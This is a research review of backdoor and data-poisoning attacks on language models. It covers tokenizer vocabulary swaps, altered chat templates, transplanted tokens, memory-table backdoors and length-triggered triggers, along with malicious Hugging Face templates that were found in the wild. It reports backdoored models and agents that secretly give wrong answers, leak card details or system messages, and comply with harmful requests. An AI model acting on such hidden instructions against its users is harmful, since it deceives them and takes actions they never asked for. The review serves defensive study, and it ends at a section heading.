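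300 × 10 × 60 = 180,000

sentence vectors, plus a few thousand to score the words. A single graphics card could probably compute these in minutes.

Getting the poisons into the training data is harder. If each target needs its own 40 poisons, ten targets on SST-2 would need 400, or more than 5% of the enlarged training set. A hundred targets would need 4,000, or more than a third of the enlarged set. At the same rate, it would take 1.6 million poisons to flip as many labels as the altered word flips in the example.

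### What the output can become

In the experiments by Gan and colleagues, the attacker chooses one label from a fixed list. They write that their formulation can be extended to other language tasks, but they test only classification.

Huang and colleagues alter the tokenizer but not the model's weights, so the model receives a different text and processes it as it always would. The output can therefore only be something the original model would have produced for some other input, apart from any words that the tokenizer's altered table changes when it turns ids back into text.

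An attacker who tampers with a chat model's tokenizer can change the question the model receives but cannot write its answer. If a user asks about one company and the tokenizer substitutes another, the reply may be misleading. To produce a particular paragraph of false advice, the attacker would have to change a few words in whatever the user typed so that the result makes the original model write that paragraph.

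Adding words gives slightly more control, but the trigger's spelling limits how many can be added. "Obama" has room for at most four, because one of its five letters has to stand for the name itself. With four added words, every fragment is a single letter, which makes the side effects on other text much worse.

Attacks that train the model can select inputs by meaning and influence the whole answer, neither of which is possible by changing a vocabulary entry. In virtual prompt injection, for example, the attacker poisons the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions, so that it gives the kind of answer the attacker wants when a user asks about a chosen topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* calls this method the state of the art among attacks with meaning-based triggers.

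### When one decision is enough

A flipped label can still do harm if someone acts on it. An attacker may need to get only one message past a filter, and the label "not offensive" could keep a post online. An attacker who writes the message, though, may find it easier to reword it than to poison the training data. The single-sentence attack makes more sense when the attacker knows in advance the exact text that someone else will submit, such as a standard notice or a published statement.

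An attacker may also need to target only a single name. Huang and colleagues imagine a government that measures public reaction to a policy with a sentiment classifier, which an attacker has altered to label every mention of the policy negative. If the policy has a distinctive name, the attacker doesn't need context, because every sentence containing the name is a target. The attack is much less suitable if people describe the policy in ordinary words.

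Gan and colleagues suggest two ways to reach more targets but test neither. One is to edit a new sentence with the same search until it lies close to the old target. The existing poison might then change the new sentence's label too. But the attacker would have to control the new text, which gives up the main advantage of a triggerless attack. An attacker with that control could also try to fool an unpoisoned model by swapping words, a method that other researchers had already developed. The poison would help only if it made the necessary edits smaller or more reliable.

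They also propose planting several backdoors in one model, each for a different sentence. The number of poisons would grow with the number of targets, and poisons for one target might interfere with those for another. Jagielski and colleagues ran a related test on images using Witches' Brew, with 500 poisons for 30 targets at once. The model misclassified an average of 7% of the targets when they were picked at random from one class, and 13% when they came from a single cluster.

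They found a similar difference when they altered a single training image to attack 30 photographs of dogs. They made ten attempts with random photographs and ten with photographs from one cluster. In the five most successful attempts of each kind, the model misclassified an average of 24% of the random photographs and 60% of the clustered ones. If text behaves similarly, planting several backdoors would work better for an attacker whose targets resemble one another, such as variants of one advertisement, than for one whose targets are unrelated sentences.

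## Laboratory tests on current large language models

Gan and colleagues attacked classifiers, and Huang and colleagues attacked classifiers, named-entity recognition models and translation models. Recent experiments mostly target chat models, which take instructions in ordinary language and can answer with any text. Without changing the weights, an attacker can therefore secretly give the model an instruction, rather than replacing one word with another and hoping that the answer changes.

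### How a formatting file can steer a chat model

The software receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The system message contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages contain the questions, and the assistant's messages contain the earlier answers. The model takes one continuous text as input, so a small program called the chat template turns the list into that text and adds markers to show where each message begins and who wrote it. The template runs at every request, before the tokenizer splits the text into tokens.

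The template is a program that assembles the model's input, so an attacker who alters it can add a sentence to the system message. The model receives that sentence in the same form as the operator's instructions, which developers train chat models to prioritize. The user sees only their question and the answer.

Unlike a vocabulary entry, a template can take the whole conversation into account. In terms of the filter function F that Jagielski and colleagues use, the model receives

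the normal text, if F(conversation) = 0,

the normal text plus a hidden instruction, if F(conversation) = 1,

and F can be any rule that the template's programming language can express.

With an instruction, the attacker can also specify the kind of answer the model should give, which allows a much wider range of answers than swapping words. The model responds as it would if its operator gave the same instruction openly, so it may refuse a harmful one.

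### Two ways to use a template

Wang and colleagues added a permanent instruction to the system message to assign the attacker's label to any text containing a trigger. The attack requires no training and, like Huang and colleagues' attack, requires the victim to download and use the altered tokenizer files.

Researchers placed a hidden instruction in the templates of six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They also tested three models that they treated as closed. Outsiders cannot change a closed model's template, so the researchers typed the same instruction into the system message. Those results show how well the models obey such an instruction, but only the company that hosts a closed model could hide one in its template.

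The table shows the ASR for six of the nine models, with the trigger "cf" at the start of each text. SMS contains genuine and spam text messages, DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, and Amazon here contains product descriptions or reviews in six categories.

| | SST-2 (%) | SMS (%) | AG's News (%) | DBPedia (%) | Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that already have the attacker's label | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
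| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 93.9 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 95.3 | 96.3 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| Mistral-Small | 100 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 16.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |

Wang and colleagues kept texts that already belonged to the target class in the test, so the first row is roughly what an attack with no effect would score. Phi-3.5-mini on SST-2 and Mistral-Small on Amazon are at or below that level. If c is the share in the first row, and the model labels all of those texts correctly, the share of the other texts that changed label is

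(ASR − c) / (1 − c).

For Phi-3.5-mini on SMS, this turns 64.8% into about 30%.

Accuracy on texts without the trigger usually stayed within a few points of its original value, but Mistral-Small's accuracy on SMS fell from 77.3% to 51.8%. A model that gave every message the attacker's label would have 50% accuracy and a 100% ASR on this balanced set. Mistral-Small came close to both figures, so it was probably applying the instruction to nearly every message, with or without the trigger.

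Wang and colleagues expect the attack to work better as models get better at following instructions. The closed models' high scores support this. The open models fit the pattern less well, since DeepSeek-7B followed the instruction far more often on the Amazon dataset than Llama-3.1-70B did, although it was much worse at the task.

The prompts included four worked examples from each class, and Llama-3.1-70B had clearly lower accuracy and ASR when tested without them. The trigger was least effective in the middle of a text. An instruction had more effect in the system message than in the user's message, which is consistent with the explanation that models prioritize system messages.

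Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, moved the check for the trigger from the model to the template. The template adds the hidden instruction only when it finds the trigger in the latest message. Otherwise the model receives exactly the text that the original template would have produced. This avoids the problem with Mistral-Small, because the model can't misapply the hidden instruction when the trigger is absent.

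They packaged the altered templates in GGUF, a format that holds a model's weights, tokenizer and template in a single file. Volunteers often convert models to GGUF and republish them, which gives an attacker an opportunity to replace the template. The attacker does not have to train the model or have access to the training data or the victim's computers.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction was to make plausible errors. They asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the original or altered template with or without the trigger in the prompt. With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. With only one of them, it changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

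The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father first wanted him to become, one model answered "a medical doctor" instead of a priest. A rule in a vocabulary table could hardly produce this error, because what counts as a plausible wrong answer depends on the question.

A second hidden instruction made the models include a web address chosen by the researchers in their answers. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when they had to hide it in the formatting, and 67% when they had to encode it. No model gave the address in the other three conditions. Repeating the tests on three models with four different programs for running them changed the success rates by less than five percentage points on average.

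### Templates and agents

A chat model can also act as an agent, using tools such as a browser or an email program to carry out a task. A hidden instruction can then make the model take an action as well as state something false. Fogel and colleagues measured this with two public test suites, in which an attack succeeds if the agent performs an action the user did not ask for.

On AgentDojo, which has tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel, the ASR was 60.9% for Mistral-8B, 68.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it was at most 0.8%. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning first, and in most failed attacks it either considered only the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, so its low ASR does not seem to come from resistance to the attack.

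On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate (ASR) for Mistral-8B reached 83.0%. The ASR for GPT-OSS-20B rose only from 17.2% to 33.5%, because the model often chose the attacker's tool even with the original template. Some defences add warnings or delimiters to keep an agent from obeying instructions in the documents it reads. These mostly had little effect because the hidden instruction arrives in the system message instead. One warning cut the ASR for Mistral-8B to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

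In a smaller demonstration, a browsing agent bought goods from a mock shop. The template reacted to words on the payment page, so the user did not have to type a trigger. In all four trials that reached this page, the agent sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase. It sent nothing in three trials that did not reach the page. The researchers also ran a coding agent five times with a trigger and five times without one. The agent linked the web application it was building to an outside script only in runs with the trigger.

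These demonstrations are too small to estimate a success rate, but they show that a template's trigger can come from a situation rather than from an attacker's text. Fogel and colleagues note that they tested only a few of the possible goals. They also found that models that follow instructions better are more exposed, but caution that this correlation does not establish the cause.

### A token that changes when it moves to another model

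Huang and colleagues gave existing words the wrong meaning. Liu and colleagues exploited cases where software has to work out a meaning for a word that was never in a model's vocabulary.

Developers sometimes combine two language models, or give one model the tokenizer of another. If the donor model has a token that the base model lacks, the base needs a new embedding for it. Copying the donor's vector would not work, because the two models arrange their embeddings differently. A tokenizer transplant therefore uses the words that both models know. It first finds weights β that rebuild the donor's vector from the donor's vectors for the shared words,

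donor vector ≈ β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β_n d_n,

and then applies the same weights to the base model's vectors for those words:

new base vector = β₁b₁ + β₂b₂ + … + β_n b_n.

This assumes that the shared words are arranged in roughly the same way in both models. Suppose the shared words are "river" and "bank", and the donor represents them as near-synonyms while the base represents "bank" mostly as a place for money.

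| Token | Weights for "river" and "bank" | Vector in the donor | Vector in the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1 and 0 | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| bank | 0 and 1 | (4, 2.9) | (1, −1) |
| An ordinary new token | 0.5 and 0.5 | (4, 2.95) | (2.5, 1) |
| The attacker's new token | 2 and −2 | (0, 0.2) | (6, 8) |

To choose its next token, a model scores each candidate by the dot product of the candidate's output vector and a vector for the text so far. If the text vector is (0.6, 0.8) in both models, "river" scores 4.8 in both. The attacker's token scores 0.16 in the donor, so the donor almost never outputs it, but it scores 10 in the base, higher than any other token in the table. The scores differ because subtracting one shared vector from the other leaves almost nothing in the donor, but in the base it leaves a long vector that points in the same direction as the base's text vectors.

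The attacker adds one token and its embedding to the donor model, then publishes the modified model. They need to read the public weights of both models and know which transplant method the victim will use. They find the new embedding by solving a set of linear equations if the victim uses the most common method, and by gradient descent otherwise.

Liu and colleagues built such tokens for 65 pairs of donor and base models. They used the default method of mergekit, a widely used tool for combining models, and checked the effect with three other methods. They measured the share of generated texts that contained the token. One small donor, Gemma-2-2B, could be used against 13 base models from five families, but each base required its own embedding. An attacker therefore has to guess which base a victim will choose, or plant several tokens.

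The token often survived later changes to the base model. Averaging the weights with those of a clean model left the planted vector unchanged. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole network, suppressed the token mainly on prompts similar to the new training data. The experiments assume that the victim's software accepts the donor's extra tokens automatically. A developer who tests new tokens before using them would be better protected.

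After the transplant, the attack needs no trigger, but only because it does not select inputs, and the token appears in answers to many kinds of prompts. This makes the attack closer to sabotage than to a backdoor, and an operator who reads a few of the base model's answers would probably notice the token.

### Memory tables

In a second study, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, attacked a component that has only recently appeared in large open models. It is a memory table that the model consults while it processes a text. The table is indexed by short runs of tokens, usually two or three, each of which leads to stored vectors. Leaving out a smoothing step, the model uses them as follows:

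new internal state = old internal state + α × v.

A small set of weights, the fusion parameters, turns the stored vectors into the vector v and computes α, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the stored vectors fit the context.

The attack by Fogel and colleagues is not training-free. They used gradient descent to train the parameters they changed. In their test on a large model, they trained only the fusion parameters and left every entry unchanged in what looks like a vocabulary table for phrases. An attacker might hope to edit a few of those entries without any training, but they did not do that.

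The first tests of the mechanism used a model with 14.2 million parameters that sorted artificial sequences into five classes. Training 72 table entries together with the fusion parameters gave an attack success rate of 96.6%, while only 0.1% of the same sequences without the trigger received the attacker's label. Training the fusion parameters alone gave a success rate of 90.3%. Training only the 72 entries gave 30.5% in a single run, so editing the table by itself looks like a weak attack, at least with this method.

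When the researchers replaced the retrieved vectors with the original ones but left the trigger in the input, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.15%, which showed that the backdoor depended on the memory. It also depended on the order of the trigger's six tokens. Reversing them reduced the ASR to 0.12%, while moving the intact trigger elsewhere in the input left the ASR at about 94%.

Memory entries are less precise than phrases in a dictionary because the model finds them with a hash, a formula that can send different phrases to the same entry. In one test, 42% of ordinary sequences used at least one of the 72 altered entries. This overlap did little harm because each phrase draws on several entries and rarely shares all of them with the trigger. When the attack could alter about 39,000 entries, the attack success rate did not improve, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 99.6%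 to 89.3%.

The large model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters released in August 2026. The attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when a certain string appeared in the prompt. It trained 32.8 million of the model's parameters, or 0.019%. A run of 750 training steps took about five hours on a single graphics card, at about 24 seconds per step. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer with usable content on two public sets of harmful requests.

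| Model and prompt | HarmBench, 115 requests (%) | AdvBench, 50 requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8 | 64.0 |

The two columns come from separately trained copies of the model. The copy trained for AdvBench reached 45.0% on HarmBench, so the attack did not depend on test requests being similar to those used in training. This copy also answered 84 of 100 harmless factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original model. The choice of trigger made a larger difference. With a phrase of three ordinary words as the trigger, the attack reached 67.0% on HarmBench, 19 points more than with the meaningless string in the table.

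On AdvBench, the judging model classified 84% of the answers as compliant, but some of them only repeated the request. Fogel and colleagues excluded these and arrived at 64%.

The researchers present the result only as proof that such a backdoor can exist, since few models yet have this kind of memory. They tested how the backdoor works internally only in the small model. Its practical advantage over an ordinary backdoor is limited. Qwen's memory parameters come in the same files as its other weights, so an attacker who can replace them could replace any of the others. Changing only the memory helps if the victim checks the rest of the model but not the memory.

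### The length of the input as a trigger

All of these triggers are words or other strings. In *MetaBackdoor*, the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model misbehaves once its input reaches a certain length. Ordinary text can then activate the backdoor without anyone adding anything to it.

A model can learn this because it uses token positions to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The researchers confirmed the explanation by manipulating the positions directly. A model with a threshold of 90 tokens gave the attacker's label to 24% of texts with 30 to 60 tokens, about the share for which that label is correct. Doubling the distances between positions, with the text unchanged, raised this to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Shifting all positions by the same amount had no effect, nor did adding padding that the model ignores.

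The attacker must add examples to the training data and estimate text lengths with a suitable tokenizer, but does not control the training. The poisoned examples are ordinary texts of the right length with the wrong label. An annotator who checked the labels could therefore spot them, unlike Gan and colleagues' poison.

The main tests used four open chat models with 4 billion to 7 billion parameters. In the basic classification test, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 91.4%, with a spread of 8.5 points. A clean model already chooses the attacker's label for about a quarter of such texts. With more poisoned examples, the ASR came close to 100%, and the attack worked on models ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

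A figure of 75% in the same study comes from a different experiment, unrelated to the 90 examples. In that experiment, the backdoor was meant to activate by itself as a conversation grew and make the model write an instruction to email the conversation to an outsider.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Correct leaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0 |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0 |
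| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75.0 |

The 75% figure comes from 24 of 32 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 87%. A leak counted as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the rest may have contained errors. The researchers did not assume that the software would send the email, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. Its practical effect would depend on whether the software carries out such instructions without asking the user.

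Length is an imprecise way to select inputs. In a further test, the model was supposed to reveal the operator's system message once the input reached 64 tokens. It revealed the message in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, and 100% from 67 tokens. Training on more harmless examples near the threshold made the boundary sharper but could reduce the peak success rate.

Clean data of the same length also weakened the backdoor, much as clean sentences near a target weaken triggerless poisoning. With 100 such training examples, an attack on one exact length succeeded 78% of the time, while an attack on all texts above a length threshold still succeeded 95% of the time. The threshold attack is more reliable but less precise, since it affects far more inputs than the attacker may want.

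An attacker can make a backdoor activate on fewer inputs by requiring both a minimum length and a specific word. When researchers tried this with the word "cf", the model at first reacted to "cf" in short texts too. It learned to require both conditions only after they added more harmless examples just below the minimum length. The backdoor partly survived fine-tuning on an unrelated task, after which the model still revealed its system message about 40% of the time.

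### Swapped words in a chat model

None of these five studies swaps entries in an existing vocabulary table, so they provide no success rate for the attack by Huang and colleagues on a chat model. The mechanism should still apply, but as in translation, the altered table could undo part of the effect when it converts the model's answer back into words. If "good" and "awful" were swapped, a summary of a positive review would be wrong only where the model used other words, for example by writing that the reviewer disliked the film.

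Only one of the five attacks, the transplant, needs neither a trigger nor a trained network, but the attacker cannot control which prompts it affects.

| Study | Component changed | Does anyone train or optimise weights? | Trigger | Must someone add text to the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Chat template | No | A word or sentence | Yes |
| Fogel and colleagues, on templates | Chat template | No | An ordinary phrase, or words on a web page | No, if the words occur naturally |
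| Liu and colleagues | Donor's tokenizer and one new embedding | The attacker optimises the new embedding | None after the transplant | No |
| Fogel and colleagues, on memory | Weights that control the memory | Yes, the attacker | A chosen string or phrase | Yes |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning data | Yes, the victim | Length of the input | No |

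## What has been found in public model repositories

People who run a language model on their own computer often download it from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. An attacker can alter a model's tokenizer or chat template and publish the result there alongside genuine versions. By November 2026, attackers had done this with chat templates. In the documented cases, they used the templates to get malware onto computers, not to falsify labels or translations.

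### The scan of November 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 model repositories public on Hugging Face on 26 November. Of these, 226,310 held models in the GGUF format, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Düzgün judged five of the GGUF repositories malicious, or about one in 45,000. By 27 November, Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five.

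Two accounts had uploaded them. One account offered two "uncensored" models, a common label for versions that refuse fewer requests, and hid a Windows program in each file after the model's weights. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so it ignored the extra data and the models worked normally. The account uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November so that the models began every answer with a command. Loading the model did no harm by itself, but a user who copied and ran that command would start the hidden program, which could steal passwords and spy on the screen.

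The other account uploaded three identical copies of a small 1.7-billion-parameter model. If the user's message contains two words that begin many ordinary questions, their template adds a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

Only this template is a backdoor in the usual sense, because it leaves other conversations unchanged. It closely resembles the templates that Fogel and colleagues tested in the laboratory, and users can trigger it with a question they would have asked anyway. The attacker made little use of a template's ability to select inputs precisely. Someone who wants to infect as many computers as possible has no reason to target a particular topic or sentence.

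### How the scan worked and what it could miss

Faisal puts the total size of the GGUF repositories at 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. A scanner doesn't have to download all of that. The template is near the start of a GGUF file, and the header states where each block of weights ends. The scanner can therefore calculate how long the file should be:

surplus = actual file size − (start of the weights section + length of that section).

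A large surplus means someone has added data the model doesn't use. Düzgün also published a tool that checks for such data and for suspicious templates. It can check a file remotely by reading only the beginning and end, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). There are more templates than GGUF repositories because models in other formats also have them, usually in a separate file. The scanner analysed the templates' code without running it. There were too many templates to read by hand, so the result depends on the rules for flagging suspicious ones, and a hidden instruction worded like ordinary advice might not be flagged.

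Neither check can reveal a backdoor trained into the weights. Both would also miss the attack by Huang and colleagues, because swapping two token ids changes neither the template nor the length of the file. Poisoned training sentences are usually not in a model repository.

A scan one day earlier would have found clean templates in the two models with the hidden program, and could have detected them only by their surplus data. The scan also covered only one site, and a copy of one of the models aimed at agents was available on Ollama, another popular source of models.

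### How far others have confirmed it

One researcher did the scan. The best outside check is Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Cornelißen queried Hugging Face on 29 November and found that it had disabled all five repositories. Faisal says Hugging Face disabled them for breaking its content policy. Cornelißen also found the copy on Ollama, with 173 downloads. The copy's checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents, matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file.

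This confirms that the file existed and was still in circulation, but it is not a second analysis of what the file does. The articles by Faisal, 黃 and ThreatRoundup all rely on Düzgün's analysis. A few news searches found no public statement by Hugging Face and no report by a major international outlet.

As Cornelißen points out, the "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is misleading, because Düzgün explains in the text that downloads are not people. A download also did not necessarily expose the user to harm. By ThreatRoundup's count, the two models with the hidden program account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, but anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received a template that never displayed the command. The other three models had 482 downloads, and their template could do harm only if the user ran the model as an agent with permission to execute commands.

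The number of infected computers is unknown and could also be higher than the download count. The count had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, it leaves out downloads from Ollama, and one person can copy a downloaded file to many computers.

### Earlier scans of chat templates

Ten months before Düzgün's scan, the same kind of search had found nothing. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026, downloading only about the first 20 megabytes of each file. Removing duplicates left about 50 different templates, few enough to read. All of them looked harmless, and he called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited". Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* (2026) reports about 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month, so the number to review depends heavily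 on which differences a reviewer ignores.

Hodgkinson's method would have caught the templates that Düzgün found in November, but not the programs hidden at the ends of the files. Hodgkinson's conclusion was reasonable in January, but it was out of date by the end of the year.

*Canary*, an undated, anonymous audit of 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 malicious templates. Twenty contain code meant to attack the computer through flaws in the software that runs the template. The other four change the model's answers without running such code. One of them adds a link to the conversation and tells the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

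The audit reports zero false positives, but it describes its results as "risk indicators", not verdicts. Dangerous code in a template doesn't prove that its author meant harm. The template with the link, for example, is in a repository with "test" in its name, so it may be someone's experiment. Düzgün's five models all date from late November. If the audit's 24 templates are older, as seems likely, they had either disappeared by then or did not meet Düzgün's standard for a malicious model.

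### The fake privacy filter

In a better-known case from May 2026, an attacker used a fake model repository to spread malware and did not need to alter a tokenizer, a template or any weights. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in April. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), someone then published a fake version with an almost identical description. Its instructions told users to run a script, which installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers.

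The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", a suspicion that The Hacker News (2026) also reports. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two simple patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. These numbers are therefore not good evidence that the attack reached a hundred times as many people as the five models in November, but the case shows how an attacker can make a new repository look popular.

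This case is better confirmed than the November scan because HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, whose security team confirmed that it broke the terms of service and removed it.

### No case of an altered vocabulary or single-sentence poison

None of these reports describes an altered vocabulary table, or correctly labelled poison aimed at one sentence. None of the scans appears to have looked for either, so their silence is weak evidence. Suppose that N such attacks exist and that a scan has a probability d of spotting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses them all is

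(1 − d)^N.

With ten attacks and a d of 0.5, the chance of missing every attack is about 0.1%, so finding none would be strong evidence that there were fewer than ten. If a scan doesn't check vocabulary tables, d is 0 and the scan will miss every attack, however many there are.

Checking the vocabulary tables would be feasible. GGUF files store them in the same section as the chat template, so Hodgkinson's program probably downloaded most of the tables needed. Someone would still have to compare each table with the original developer's.

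Single-sentence poison would be much harder to find because its sentences would be in a dataset, while these scans covered models. A victim who noticed the one wrong label would probably take it for an ordinary model error, so even a successful attack might go unreported.

Attackers may also have little reason to use either method. They can profit immediately from a stolen password or cryptocurrency wallet, but a wrong label is valuable only to someone with an interest in that text. Later in November, attackers used at least 3,501 pages on Hugging Face to advertise fake tools for the game Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026). The pages led visitors to password-stealing software, in some cases by persuading them to copy and run a command. The hidden-program models involved the same trick, except that the model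 displayed the command.

This explanation applies to criminals who want money. An attacker who wants to protect a politician's reputation or keep a post online might accept a less profitable method, and would also have good reason to avoid the hidden programs and suspicious commands that malware scanners look for.

Some evidence suggests that harmful material on Hugging Face can go unnoticed for a long time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that in October 2026 the security company Aikido found 42 fake login and payment pages there, 23 of which had been online for more than a year. Aikido cautions that the pages' age doesn't show how long they caught victims. Two swapped entries in a vocabulary table would be harder to notice than a fake login page, which is visible to anyone who opens it.

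Hugging Face has not treated altered templates as a flaw in its platform. Pillar Security (2025), where Fogel did the template research, reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models. Both companies left it to users to vet the models they download. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which excludes many language models.

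The scans suggest that chat templates are used maliciously, but rarely. The best reason to think the other two attacks are rare is that most attackers have easier ways to make money, since the lack of known cases is only weak evidence.

### The steps from publication to harm

An attack causes harm only if every step after publication succeeds. The table compares the documented attacks with the two that do not appear in these reports.

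| Attack | What the attacker must get into use | What must then happen | Final step before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake privacy filter | A repository with a script | Someone downloads it | The user runs the script |
| Template that displays a command | A model file with a hidden program and an altered template | Someone downloads the file after the template has changed and uses the supplied template | The user copies and runs the command |
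| Template aimed at agents | A model file with an altered template | Someone runs the model as an agent, and a message contains the trigger | The model obeys, and the software lets it run the command |
| Altered vocabulary table | A model with an altered tokenizer | Someone uses the model with that tokenizer on text containing the chosen word | Someone relies on the wrong output |
| Single-sentence poison | A few dozen sentences in someone else's training data | The victim trains on them in a way that preserves the effect, and the exact target sentence arrives | Someone relies on the wrong label |

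An attack can harm far fewer people when it depends on more steps. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people download a model and each later step happens half the time. If the only later step is running a script, the attack harms 500 people. With an altered vocabulary table, a person must use the model for real work, keep the supplied tokenizer, get a wrong output because of the altered word, and rely on that output. These four steps leave about 62 people harmed.

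The real probabilities are unknown and surely differ between steps. The easiest step for the attacker is probably getting users to keep the supplied tokenizer, at least with GGUF files, which include it. Some programs let users supply their own template, but users have to do so deliberately. If a classifier's tokenizer comes in separate files, a careful user could get those files from the original developer, though few would have a reason to.

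Getting downloads is harder for an unknown account. The account behind the hidden programs advertised "uncensored" models and created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting. An attacker with an altered sentiment classifier would need a similar way to attract users whose texts contain the chosen word. If the attacker were targeting a single government office or company, thousands of downloads would be useless if that target used another model.

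Besides the number of steps, it matters whether any step requires a mistake that a cautious person would avoid. The fake filter and the hidden program do harm only if the user runs an unfamiliar script or command. With an altered vocabulary table, the user does nothing unusual after downloading the model, and antivirus software has no harmful program to detect. Single-sentence poison doesn't require the victim to download a model from the attacker, but its success depends on one organisation's training run and one sentence, so an attacker can't make up for a low chance of success by reaching more people.

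## Tests of detection and verification

A defender can inspect the texts a model receives, the data it learned from, its weights, or the files that come with it. The two attacks leave traces in different places.

| What the defender inspects | Single-sentence poison | Altered vocabulary table |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | No trace, because nobody changes the target sentence | No trace in the text, only in the token ids |
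| Training data | A few dozen sentences in an unusual part of the feature space | No trace |
| Weights | A slightly shifted decision boundary | No trace |
| Tokenizer files | No trace | Two or more changed entries |

Researchers have tested only some of these combinations. For the rest, one has to reason from how a defence works.

### Rewriting the input

Gan and colleagues tried three defences that change a text before the classifier receives it. The first, the perplexity-based ONION, gives each word the score

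perplexity of the text − perplexity of the text without that word

and deletes words that score above a threshold. Back-translation turns the text into German and then back into English, which tends to lose a meaningless string. Syntactic paraphrasing rewrites the text in a fixed grammatical pattern, which can destroy a trigger that consists of a certain sentence structure.

The results appear to be for SST-2, although the original caption names all three datasets.

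| | No defence (%) | ONION (%) | Back-translation (%) | Syntactic paraphrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, inserted rare word | 100 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 58.3 |
| ASR, grammatical structure as trigger | 98.1 | 98.0 | 91.6 | 62.0 |
| ASR, learned combination of words as trigger | 97.2 | 92.9 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| ASR, single-sentence poison | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 76.0 |
| Accuracy of a clean model | 92.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 | 82.0 |

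The single-sentence attack has the highest average ASR under the three defences, and Gan and colleagues take this as evidence that it is hard to defend against. But all three defences work by disrupting something an attacker added to the test sentence, and this attack adds nothing to it. The defences also leave the poison in the training set, so the results are little evidence of how the attack would fare against defences that inspect training data. The results mainly show that the attack survives rewording, probably because a paraphrase stays close to the target in the feature space.

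Even the 76% may overstate the attack's success. Syntactic paraphrasing raises the clean model's error rate from about 8% to 18%, so some targets may have received the attacker's label only because the paraphrasing garbled them. The ONION result is also worth checking, because the poisoned model's accuracy and ASR match the undefended figures to the last published digit, while the clean model lost a point of accuracy.

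*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* reports a much larger loss of accuracy with ONION, from 95% to 58% on SST-2. The difference may come from ONION's threshold, which determines how many ordinary words it deletes.

Huang and colleagues tested no defence against their attack. ONION would probably not help, because it computes perplexity with a separate language model, whose tokenizer encodes "good" correctly. Back-translation might replace "good" with "nice" and avoid the altered entry, but a translator normally leaves a name such as "Obama" unchanged.

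### Filtering the training data

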